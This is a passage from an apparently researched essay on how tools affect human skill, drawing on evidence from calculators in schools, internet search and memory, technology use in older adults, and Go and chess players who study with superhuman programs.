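Other research measures opinions about performance with AI. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026) describes a survey of experienced auditors at a German firm about whether AI improved the quality and efficiency of their work. Even if AI did improve their work, a survey like this could also have produced very positive answers at the accounting firm in 2014.

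Some experienced auditors may use AI too little to lose much skill. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments on auditors' aversion to AI, in which highly experienced participants largely ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. This fits the theory's prediction that experts rely on programs less than novices do. It also suggests that firms should worry first about junior staff.

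In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose a more direct test. They predict that after generative AI automates part of their work, auditors will feel less motivated and show poorer judgement in a later task. The two experiments could reveal an immediate drop in effort, but finding a loss like the accounting firm's would require retesting the same auditors after years of using AI.

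## Pocket calculators in schools

Schools regularly test their pupils, while audit firms rarely test what their staff can do without the software. When cheap calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, researchers could therefore give the same arithmetic test to children who had used them in lessons and children who had not. The two main reviews of this research cover 133 studies in total, far more than there are on pilots or endoscopists.

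### The dispute

By the end of the 1970s, at least three-quarters of American schoolchildren owned a calculator or could borrow one. Opponents feared that children with calculators would lose the ability to calculate on paper and that their maths scores would fall. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (Suydam, 1981) describes a survey of 194 Missouri teachers in which 43% expected pupils to get worse at computing, but 84% thought schools should have calculators available.

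But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association of maths teachers, supported using calculators in schools. It argued in *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) that they make pupils concentrate on analysing a problem and choosing the right operations. Its *Agenda for Action* (1980) called on schools to take full advantage of calculators and computers "at all grade levels". Anthony Ralston, a mathematician who chaired a national task force on the curriculum, told Education Week (1988) that there was "just as much knowing through doing with calculators" as with pencil and paper.

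Much of the argument was about when children should get calculators, not whether. In its 1980 document, NCTM accepted that young children needed to learn number skills without a calculator. In a national survey the year before, 67% of educators and 88% of parents and school board members wanted pupils to learn pencil-and-paper methods first.

Britain had a similar debate. The Cockcroft Report, an official inquiry into maths teaching, concluded in 1982 that calculators did not harm basic computation, and asked examination boards to allow them for all pupils by 1985. But *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* (Foxman and Duffin, 1997) reports that many teachers resisted. An international study in the early 1980s found that calculators had barely influenced maths lessons in the countries taking part.

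Many of the early studies were weak. *A Pocket Calculator Experiment with Fifth and Sixth Graders* (1977) concluded that calculators had not seriously eroded children's basic skills, but it covered only a few pupils at one school. The control group also improved unusually fast, perhaps because the experiment took half of the slower pupils out of the class, which left the teacher more time for the rest. Combining many studies can average out chance effects like this one.

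### Tests with and without a calculator

Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) combined 79 reports on calculators in American schools. He published the results with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. Aimee Ellington analysed 54 more studies in 2003. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that reviews research on teaching, compared the two analyses in 2018.

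Both reviews used standard deviations to measure the difference between pupils taught with calculators and pupils taught without them. An effect of 0.14, for example, would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

| Average effect on calculation | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without a calculator | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Tests with a calculator | 0.64 | 0.41 |

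The first row shows how pupils performed without a calculator. The earlier review found a small gain, and the later one, Ellington's, found practically no difference. EEF gives more weight to Ellington's review because it is newer and more rigorous. These results suggest that using calculators in lessons did not make pupils worse at calculating by hand, and may not have made them better. However, Ellington found a gain of 0.17 on a broader measure of mathematical skills without a calculator.

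The second row gives results for pupils who could use calculators in the test. An average pupil would move up to about the 74th percentile in the earlier review and the 66th in the later one. These gains are large, but they do not show that pupils learned more arithmetic, because a pupil who multiplies 38 by 47 on a calculator will usually beat one who does it on paper. The results also indicate that the benefit of teaching with calculators depended heavily on whether pupils could use them in the test.

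Both reviews also found gains of about 0.2 in problem solving and a similar improvement in attitudes to maths. Ellington's results varied widely between studies for reasons she could not fully explain, so some classes may have lost skill and others gained it even where the average effect was near zero.

### The exception at age nine

Hembree found one clear exception, in Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten. Pupils in that grade who used calculators over a sustained period did worse on basic skills when tested without them. The effect was −0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil down to about the 44th percentile.

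This result could be due to chance. It comes from seven studies, and a reviewer who tests ten grades separately has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if calculators have no effect in any of them. But American schools teach multiplication and division of larger numbers at about this age, so a calculator would replace practice in the skills the children are learning.

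Vanderbilt University (2008) describes an experiment with slightly younger children that supports this explanation. Third graders spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers themselves and checked them on a calculator, while others read the answers off it, and then everyone took a test. Reading the answers made no difference to pupils who could already multiply fairly well, but those who could not did worse than similar pupils who had worked the answers out. One lesson is too short to show lasting harm, but the result suggests that the same use of a calculator can hinder some children without affecting others.

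Comparisons between countries fit the same pattern. EEF cites an analysis of a 2007 international survey in which nine- and ten-year-olds scored lower in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them. Among pupils four years older, scores were higher in countries that allowed free use than in countries that banned calculators. However, countries differ in far more than their calculator rules. In an earlier survey, Korea and Switzerland, which kept calculators out of classrooms until late, scored well, as did France and the Soviet Union, which allowed them.

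### Why most pupils kept their arithmetic

The pupils in these studies were still learning arithmetic by hand. Hembree's favourable result applies to calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". The pupils also had to sit tests without a calculator, which gave them and their teachers a reason to keep practising by hand. The accountants who forgot how to calculate depreciation had gone seven years without such a test.

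Many pupils also used calculators very little. In the Missouri survey, only 35% of teachers, and 14% of those in primary classes, had ever used them in maths lessons. Low use cannot explain the results of the experiments, in which pupils did use calculators, but it is a good reason not to treat steady national scores as evidence that heavy use is safe.

From 1986, the Calculator-Aware Number project in England gave children calculators from the age of six and did not teach them the standard written methods, such as long multiplication in columns. Teachers instead encouraged mental methods, such as splitting 47 + 38 into 40 + 30 and 7 + 8.

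In 1998 Kenneth Ruthven compared pupils who had spent their primary years in project schools with pupils from other schools. According to EEF, the project pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it. They also used calculators less and mental methods more. Access to a calculator had not made them dependent on it, apparently because they had learned other methods and had practised choosing between them.

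Written methods may therefore not be necessary to protect pupils' skills, as long as pupils keep practising some way of calculating for themselves. But the project schools had volunteered, and their teachers received a lot of support, so an ordinary school that simply handed out calculators might get a different result. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) also reports that the project had no clear overall effect on pupils' later results. In a similar Australian project, which had control groups from the start, long-term calculator users understood number concepts better, especially place value (the fact that the 4 in 47 means forty).

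Foxman and Duffin concluded that schools could teach children to calculate well either by teaching mental arithmetic before allowing calculators or by teaching the two together. Duffin had evaluated the English project, so she was not a neutral judge of the second approach. Neither approach had been common in British schools.

### Short studies and adult users

The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers short periods and is mostly old. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Final Report*, published in 2008 for the US government, found only 11 studies that met its standards, all but one of them at least 20 years old. These studies showed little or no effect of calculators on calculation, problem solving or understanding over up to a year. The panel said they could not be used to judge the effects of children using calculators for many years from an early age.

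Ellington's review has a similar gap. Most of its studies tested pupils immediately after the teaching ended, and too few tested them again later to show what they retained. The studies could therefore miss a small loss of fluency each year.

Lutsic and Zhang's *Driving Assessment Scores with Effective Calculator Implementation* found no relationship between American eighth graders' scores in 2019 and how often they used calculators in lessons. Pupils who used them in tests and quizzes scored higher. Schools may give calculators more freely to stronger classes, or to weaker ones, so these correlations could hide an effect in either direction.

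Neither meta-analysis looked beyond school, so they don't show how calculators affect adults. Someone who learned long division at ten and has used a calculator for the thirty years since has had no lessons or tests to maintain the skill. The pilots who stopped flying for four months became worse at recalling procedures, and long division is also a procedure. Most adults have probably become slower at it, regardless of how calculators affected them at school.

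The evidence on whether calculators have weakened pupils' maths is poor. British university teachers complained in 1995 that new maths students were weaker than before, and some blamed calculators, but these were impressions. National surveys of British pupils found that number scores fell between 1982 and 1987, while calculators were spreading. Scores in some other topics, such as probability, rose over the same years, so schools may have moved teaching time from number work to those topics. In the same surveys, pupils with higher number scores tended to have more experience with calculators, perhaps because richer families were more likely to own one.

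Most adults lose little if they can't do long division, since nearly everyone carries a calculator in their phone. Estimation matters more, because it is how people notice that they have pressed the wrong key or that a bill is ten times too high. The earlier meta-analysis found that pupils who used calculators were slightly better at estimating, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### England's primary schools

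Governments have sometimes restricted calculators anyway. In the 1990s John Marks, writing for the think tank Centre for Policy Studies, called for a ban on calculators in England's national tests. Tes' *Calculators under fire again* reports that he cited Britain's poor results in the 1981 international maths study. But Foxman and Duffin point out that pupils sat those tests before calculators were generally available in British schools, so calculators cannot have caused the low scores.

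In 2011 the schools minister, Nick Gibb, asked for a review of calculators in primary schools. He argued that using them too young undermined the arithmetic children would need later, according to Tes' *Minister's critics multiply as he says*. The Department for Education's *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed* cited as its main evidence that one in five 11-year-olds had failed to reach the expected level in maths, and that school inspectors had found most of a group of 20 successful schools introduced calculators only at the very end of primary school. From 2014 England's national maths tests for 11-year-olds no longer included a calculator paper.

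Neither piece of evidence shows that calculators did any harm. The inspectors' report covered only successful schools. If unsuccessful schools also introduced calculators late, the timing does not explain the success. Surveys had long found that primary teachers seldom used calculators, so calculators are unlikely to have been a major cause of the poor results. EEF's review gives better support for some caution. EEF advises against daily use in primary schools, based on the Grade 4 result and a five-year English study in which pupils who had calculators on most days did worse. Pupils who rarely had them also did worse. In secondary schools, EEF recommends more frequent and less restricted use.

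### One step or the whole problem

Margondai and colleagues cite the two meta-analyses as evidence against the fear that AI will erode thinking, saying that calculators improved pupils' skills. When pupils calculated without the machine, Ellington's result was closer to no harm than to improvement. Margondai and colleagues also say AI might be different because calculators left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative AI can do that too.

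Suppose a school buys 24 boxes of 36 pencils and hands out 150 pencils. To find how many are left, a pupil with a calculator still has to see that she must multiply and then subtract. If she enters the numbers correctly, she gets 714. If she types 63 instead of 36, the multiplication gives 1,512, and she can catch the error by comparing that with a rough estimate of 20 × 40, or 800. Henry Kepner, then NCTM's president, described the calculator in The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up?* as "the tool you use once the student has made the strategic decision".

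If a pupil types the whole question into a chatbot, it can choose the method, do the sums and write out the answer, so she offloads the whole problem instead of one step. Her only remaining task is to check the answer, which requires having already learned how to solve such problems. The calculator studies did not test this kind of use. Even with the graphic calculators in 22 of Ellington's 54 studies, which can draw the curve of an equation, a pupil had to decide which equation to enter.

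However, how much a tool takes over also depends on what the user is trying to learn. A calculator that multiplies 24 by 36 does one step of the pencil problem for a 15-year-old, but the whole exercise for a nine-year-old who is learning to multiply. The main signs of harm come from children at about that stage: the Grade 4 result, the third graders who could not yet multiply, and the international scores at age nine or ten. Each is weak evidence by itself, but together they suggest that a tool is most likely to hold learners back when it does what they are supposed to be practising.

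The calculator research is a reasonable precedent for AI that does a routine step for someone who has already learned it and still chooses the method. It is much less reassuring about pupils who give AI whole problems they cannot yet solve. Researchers have begun to study that use in trials of chatbots. Schools can still teach and examine pupils without AI, as they taught and tested arithmetic without calculators, but a pupil whose chatbot does all the homework will have much less practice before the exam.

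## Internet search, memory and self-knowledge

A calculator does one step of a problem, while a search engine finds pages that experts and others have written. Its users must choose the search terms, decide which pages to trust and work out what applies to them. A person with chest pain can read much of what a doctor would read, but still has to judge whether the description fits. Medicine is a good place to test whether search engines have made lay people better judges, because doctors can say which answers are right.

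### Diagnosis before and after a search

In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave each of 5,000 American adults a short medical case and asked them to imagine it was happening to a close relative. The 48 cases ranged from minor viral illnesses to heart attacks. Participants named the three most likely diagnoses and chose how urgently the relative needed care. They then searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

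| | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the three named | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Correct judgement of urgency | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Average anxiety (out of 5) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

An urgency judgement counted as correct if it correctly identified whether the case needed care that day or could wait. For comparison, 21 primary care doctors who assessed the cases without the internet got 95.7% of the diagnoses and 91.2% of the urgency judgements right. Searching therefore closed about a tenth of the gap with doctors in diagnosis and none of it in urgency.

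Levine and Mehrotra report that 85% of people kept their original diagnosis after searching, though the true share is probably lower. The other 15% includes only people who went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one (9.6%) or from right to wrong (5.4%), so anyone who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another seems to have counted as not changing. After searching, people corrected about one in five wrong diagnoses and replaced about one in nine right diagnoses with wrong ones. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that people may have looked for pages that supported their first idea. But participants also said useful information was slightly difficult to find, so some may have kept their diagnosis because they found no reason to change it.

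The result for urgency matters more in practice, since people decide whether to call an ambulance based on how urgent they think the problem is. Before searching, people named the right condition in only 40% of the emergencies but recognised 87% of them as urgent, so they could evidently often spot an emergency without a diagnosis. Searching didn't frighten them into choosing more urgent care, which some governments had feared when they ran campaigns telling people not to google their symptoms.

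The study had no group that simply thought about the case for another 12 minutes, so some of the small gain in diagnosis may have come from having a second try. In *Consulting Dr. Google*, Siebenhaar and Alpers (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people either to search or to rely on what they knew. In the first of two experiments, 243 adults read about a friend who was grieving or had symptoms of depression or social phobia (an intense fear of social situations), then answered seven questions about the problem and its treatment.

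For social phobia, the searchers got 76% of the answers right, compared with 58% for the control group, and 59% of searchers could name the disorder, compared with 9% of the control group. For depression, the two groups did almost equally well (82% and 81%), and for grief the searchers did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A second experiment with 252 people again found a gain for social phobia and none for depression or anorexia. Searching helped most with the condition people knew least about, so Levine and Mehrotra's small average gain may hide larger gains for unfamiliar conditions.

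Both studies measured how people performed with search, and neither tested whether they could recognise the same condition a month later without it. Levine and Mehrotra's data suggest that people learn more from experience than from a search. Participants in poor health were 16 percentage points more likely to give a correct diagnosis than otherwise similar people in excellent health, almost four times the gain from searching. Levine and Mehrotra thought that tools built for self-diagnosis might help more than a general search, and researchers have since tried chatbots on similar cases.

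### The "Google effect" on memory

People who can easily look something up again have less reason to remember it. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments on this in *Science*, and the result became known as the "Google effect". Their paper made two claims, and later evidence has supported one much more than the other.

One claim was that people automatically think of the internet when they face a question they can't answer. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* (Hesselmann, 2020) describes the experiment behind this claim. Participants answered a set of easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue, while keeping a six-digit number in mind. After hard questions, they took longer to identify the colour of words such as "Google" and "browser", as if their meaning had been distracting.

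Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment and 20 others for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. They found no significant effect among their first 104 participants, nor after increasing the number to 234. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word too often, had made people remember one number for a whole block of words instead of a new number for each word, and had used outdated computer terms from 2006. Hesselmann changed all three and still found no effect. The results from the 89 people in his analysis were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty* (Shaw, 2022) reports another failure to find the effect, which leaves this claim with little support.

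The 2018 project did not test the other claim, that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only one replication of the 2011 paper, and it failed, so a reader could easily conclude that the memory finding had failed too.

Sparrow's participants typed trivia statements into a computer and remembered them less well when they expected to have them later. This finding has held up fairly well. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it in two experiments among people who had seen in a practice round that the computer saved files reliably, but not among people who had seen that it was unreliable. This makes sense if people decide how much to remember based on how much they trust the computer to save it.

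*Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of similar experiments without a search engine. In the paper's own version, participants wrote down lists of words and used them in three memory tests, which taught them to rely on the lists. They then took two more tests without a list, but the researchers warned them beforehand about only one. In earlier studies, where people had to recall the words unprompted, those who had expected to have their list often did worse by 0.8 standard deviations or more, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 21st. When people only had to say whether they had seen a word before, Kelly and colleagues found that those who had expected the list did slightly worse. People who expected to have the list spent less time studying, which explained part of the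 loss but not all of it.

None of this shows that external stores erode memory. In Kelly's experiments, the same people remembered more on the test for which they had received a warning, so they could still memorise but had done so less. The effect is also not specific to the internet. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that Sparrow's study had not involved the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same result.

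Remembering less of one thing can also help people remember another. In three experiments by Storm and Stone, summarized by the Association for Psychological Science, people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second better. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable, or when the first file contained too little to interfere with remembering the second.

The broadest review, Gong and Yang's *Google effects on memory* (2024), combined 35 comparisons covering 30,889 people and found a moderate average effect. That average is weak evidence about memory because it pools memory tests with measures as different as brain activity and people's confidence in their own intelligence, and the individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. The narrower experiments are better evidence, although they cover word lists and trivia over minutes, and none has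 followed a person's memory through years of searching.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Whether forgetting looked-up information does any harm depends on how well people judge their own knowledge. Suppose a father looks up how high a baby's temperature can safely rise. A month later he may remember the figure, or only which website gave it, which is nearly as good as long as he has his phone. The worst outcome is that he feels sure of a figure he never properly learned, because then he will not look it up again.

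*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on how searching the internet affects people's estimates of their own knowledge. In the basic design, some people searched the internet for explanations of everyday things and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain, without help, the answers to questions on unrelated topics. The searchers rated themselves higher, although they had looked up nothing about those topics and so their searches gave them no reason to be more confident.

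Fisher and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The difference remained when both groups read the same explanations for the same time and only one group had to search for them, so it was not due to searchers reading better material or spending longer on it. A further experiment found that the result was not explained by participants misunderstanding the question and rating how well they could explain something with the internet to hand. Nor did searching make people feel cleverer in general, since searchers did not rate themselves higher on questions the internet could not help with. Information Literacy (2015), a blog about research on the subject, noted that the illusion appeared even when a search found nothing useful.

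These experiments compared people's self-ratings but did not grade the explanations they could give. They show searching raised people's opinion of themselves without good reason, but not how inaccurate that opinion was. Most people probably overrate themselves to begin with. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of someone who believes they know how a toilet works until they try to explain it.

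*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments and found a likely reason for it. In the last experiment, some participants were shown a list of results with short previews before they read the explanations, without searching themselves. They became as confident as people who had searched. Seeing part of the text first seems to make the full text feel familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for understanding. This would explain the results for topics people had just read about better than Fisher's results for unrelated topics, so there may be more than one cause.

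In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, Ward (2021) found a similar confusion about facts in eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory. They also overestimated how much they would know without the internet, according to the summary reprinted by Bownds (2021). The overestimate is stronger evidence of a mistake than a high self-rating, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong.

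In one of Ward's experiments, people answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They later saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether each answer had come from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users were worse at this and more often credited their own knowledge for answers they had found online, according to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*. Ward thinks quick, seamless searches are hard to remember. If he is right, a tool that makes the source of its answers more noticeable could reduce the confusion without making the answers worse.

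People mistook knowledge available elsewhere for their own long before search engines. *Too humble for words* describes research in which people rated their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher after hearing that experts understood it. The accountants who lost their grasp of depreciation had also felt that they could get the knowledge from the software whenever they needed it. A search engine makes far more knowledge feel accessible, so it may give people more opportunities to make the same mistake.

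But searching does not make people overconfident about everything. Levine and Mehrotra's participants were no more confident after searching, and Siebenhaar and Alpers' participants felt no better prepared to decide on treatment, even when they had learned a good deal about social phobia. These people were judging a particular case, while Fisher's and Ward's participants were judging their own mental abilities. Overconfidence may be a greater risk in the next decision, which people make without searching because they think they already know the answer, than in the one they make right after a search.

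### Technology use and ageing

Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age was about 69 at the start. The odds of cognitive impairment were less than half as high among people who used digital technology as among those who didn't (an odds ratio of 0.42, with a plausible range of 0.35 to 0.52). If 20% of non-users were impaired, for example, about 9.5% of users would be. If relying on computers slowly damaged people's minds, we would expect the opposite pattern among the older people who have used them longest.

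Technology could protect people by giving them new things to learn or keeping them in touch with friends. But the same pattern would appear if technology had no effect and healthier people used it more. In the invented example below, 500 people are in good health and 500 are in poor health, and using technology doesn't change anyone's risk.

| Became impaired (invented figures) | Good health | Poor health | Everyone |
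|---|---|---|---|
| Technology users | 40 of 400 (10%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 85 of 550 (15%) |
| Non-users | 10 of 100 (10%) | 105 of 350 (30%) | 115 of 450 (26%) |

Within each health group, users and non-users have exactly the same risk. When the groups are combined, users appear to have a much lower risk, with an odds ratio of 0.53, because most of them were healthy to begin with. Education and income could create the same misleading association, since better-off people buy more devices and tend to have less dementia.

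The usual remedy is to compare people with similar health, income and education, as in the two middle columns. Benge and Scullin found that the association remained significant when studies accounted for such differences, and when the analysis included only the highest-quality studies. In their summary of the work, Benge and Scullin (2026) say they also examined whether collecting data digitally made a difference, a sensible precaution because people used to computers have an advantage in on-screen tests.

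So the recorded differences between users and non-users cannot explain the whole pattern, but unrecorded differences or the early stages of dementia still might. Someone whose memory is starting to fail may give up online banking years before a doctor diagnoses anything, and a study that begins in between will count that person as a non-user who later became impaired. The studies lasted about six years on average, which is too short to exclude this. The association was also weaker in the analysis of how fast people declined (a hazard ratio of 0.74), as one would expect if part of the pattern came from people who had already declined and stopped using technology. Benge and Scullin call for research that tests causation in both directions.

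A randomised trial avoids these problems. Slegers and colleagues (2009) taught healthy older people with no experience of the internet how to use it, and found no effect on their cognitive abilities, according to Gong and Yang. The trial provides no evidence that internet use protects or harms cognition, though one trial cannot rule out a small or slow effect.

Benge and Scullin's result makes it unlikely that ordinary technology use has done great damage to older people's minds, since a very large health advantage among users would have to be hiding the damage. It does not conflict with the experiments on memory and self-knowledge, because a person can forget a saved list or overrate their understanding of tornadoes without being any closer to dementia. The studies covered technology of every kind, and their participants had finished school and learned to remember things long before they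 could search online. The studies therefore offer little guidance about people who have had a search engine since childhood, for whom the worry is never-skilling.

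## Chess and Go programs stronger than any human

Records of professional chess and Go games provide the clearest evidence that an expert-level tool can improve people's unaided judgement. Players study with programs that can beat any human, then compete without them, and databases record each move. Every tournament therefore tests how well players do without the tool, whereas studies of search engines have seldom tested people again after taking the search engine away.

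Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Until 2016 professionals thought no program could beat them. That March AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Players could study AlphaGo's games but could not run the program. In February 2017 an update made Leela, a program anyone could use, stronger than any human, and the open-source Leela Zero followed in October.

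### Seventy years of Go moves

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another program much stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo simulated 10,000 ways the game might go, picked its own move, and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player had actually made. The score for the player's move is

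decision quality = 100 − (win chance after KataGo's move − win chance after the player's move).

A player who makes the same move as KataGo scores 100. If KataGo estimates the player's chance of winning at 52% after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

After adjusting for differences between players, the researchers found that decision quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. They had expected more improvement in the earlier decades. Professionals may still have improved during that time in the later fighting or the endgame, which the study would have missed because it scored only the first 60 moves of each game.

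A game's first new move is the one that produces a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. After strong programs arrived, players made that move earlier in the game, and their new moves were better than those played before.

| Average quality, compared with other moves before the programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

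New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves, but afterwards they were almost as good. Only one of the 60 moves scored in each game is the first new move, so better new moves directly account for very little of the overall rise. New ideas could still have mattered indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled well.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar rise when they used a different program, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's update, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a fall of 31%. Over a player's 15 moves in the opening, this improvement adds up to roughly 11 points against an opponent who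 has not improved.

### Could something else explain the rise?

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' openings. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21. Players responded better when an opponent departed from the program's line. To check whether players were only repeating new ideas from programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, and the rise in new moves hardly shrank.

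These tests rule out memorising as the whole explanation, but it could still be a large part. Players may have memorised a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, since it may be KataGo's second choice or another program's first. Go players also learn standard sequences for a single corner, which they can reuse when the rest of the board is new. Choi and colleagues found that players increasingly chose the move the program ranked first. A player who remembers a good move is still playing unaided, but has gained knowledge more than judgement.

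Players may also have worked harder after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who said it had made him realise that he "must study Go more". But the timing suggests that motivation alone does not explain the improvement. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found almost no change in the quality of play in the 19 months between that match and the release of Leela Zero, and clear improvement only afterwards. Professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs did not improve, though they probably also had less time to practise.

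The three researchers conclude that players need to see a program's reasoning as well as its moves. Leela Zero shows the win chance for each possible move and how play would probably continue. But unlike AlphaGo, it also let players analyse their own games whenever they liked, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the explanations from the value of having the program.

Extra practice against a computer does not seem to be enough either. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals. They also found a smaller gain in Japan, where players had less exposure to the new programs, than in China and South Korea. None of these studies recorded how long individual players studied. If players studied more because the programs made study more rewarding, any resulting improvement would still be an effect of the programs.

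A harder problem is that KataGo and Leela Zero, which judge the moves, learned Go in much the same way as the programs that professionals study with. If these programs share stylistic habits that don't help win games, players who copy those habits will get higher scores without becoming stronger. Win rates can show whether the players whose scores rose most also began to win more, but not whether professionals as a whole have improved, because every game still has one winner and one loser.

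Younger professionals' scores rose more than older players' did, and their win rate against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. Some of that increase may have come from the older players ageing. After adjusting for other differences, Choi's team estimated the gain at 2.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that at least part of the improvement was real. The programs are also so much stronger than humans that their preferred moves are unlikely to be mostly matters of style.

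### The middle of the game

The improvement is much less certain later in the game. Shin, Kim and Kim found that Korean professionals played moves 1 to 50 better after the open-source programs came out, but found no change in moves 51 to 140. Professional games last 216 moves on average, and players' moves fall furthest short of the program's in the middle of the game, so the clearest improvement came in a part where they had less room to improve.

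Choi's results follow the same pattern. Younger players gained 0.20 points more per move than older ones over the first 30 moves, but only 0.05 points more over the first 180. About two-thirds of the total difference over 180 moves came from the first 30, which leaves roughly 0.02 points per move for the other 150. These figures show only how much more the younger players gained, so older players may have improved in the middle game too.

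One likely reason is that openings resemble each other, so a player who studies one today may use the lesson next week. By the middle of the game, the stones interact in ways that rarely recur, and a player has to rely on general principles. A program shows the best move and the estimated chance of winning, but not the principle behind the move.

The measure could also miss some improvement. When one player is far ahead, even a bad move barely changes the win chance. If both players now open well, more games will still be close at move 80, and the same mistake will lower the win chance by more than it used to. Players could then be making fewer middle-game mistakes without their scores rising. The evidence so far supports a substantial improvement in the opening, but it doesn't settle whether players have improved in the rest of the game.

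### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

Chess players could train with computers decades earlier. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used a historical difference in access to estimate the effect of this training. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but almost no players in the Soviet Union had them until about 1989 because of a trade embargo and the lack of a Soviet product. The researchers followed about 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

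Western players pulled ahead after 1977 and Soviet players caught up after 1989, as expected if the computers helped. The two groups had been developing in parallel before 1977, which makes it less likely that they were already diverging.

The average gain from access was about 11 points of Elo, the rating system that chess and Go players use. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

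1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. For 11 points this comes to 51.6%, instead of 50% between equals. The estimate is probably too low for people who trained with a computer, because it covers everyone who could have bought one, whether or not they did.

Only players weaker than the best chess computer on sale benefited. Early machines played at an amateur level, so masters could learn little from them, just as Go professionals gained nothing from Crazy Stone. Players with fewer chess events nearby gained more, which suggests that computers replaced human opponents who were hard to find. The difference between stronger and weaker players in the same region is also good evidence that computers caused the gains, since most political or economic changes would have affected both groups.

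Although players with access to computers got better results overall, they were less successful at taking advantage of an opponent's blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because a computer does not get tired or lose concentration, so people who train with it see fewer of the sudden mistakes that humans make.

### A century of chess moves

*Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) used a modern chess program to assess moves by world champions and their opponents in more than 24,000 games played between 1890 and 2014. According to Cosmos, the share of moves that matched the program's choice rose from 44% early on to 52% in the 1990s and 60% by 2010. The steepest rise came in the 1990s, when strong chess programs reached home computers.

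Chess players, unlike Go players, had been improving for a century before they had a machine to learn from. Engines may have helped them improve faster, since the timing fits, but the internet was also giving players opponents and millions of recorded games. Strittmatter and colleagues found that the age at which players performed well shifted between generations, and that greater experience could explain the shift. Young players may therefore have improved partly because computers let them play and study far more.

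*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million moves from the games of the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors in each year from 1985 to 2021. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the top 20 players' share of best moves rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with 8 in the study of world champions. The top players improved gradually, while the juniors improved suddenly around 1999 and the seniors did so in the mid-2010s. The seniors' jump may only reflect how few of their moves were on record in earlier years.

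Top players' accuracy correlated strongly with the strength of the best engine each year (r = .75), but any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. The juniors' jump is better evidence, because it came when home engines were approaching the strength of the best humans and the juniors were still learning the game.

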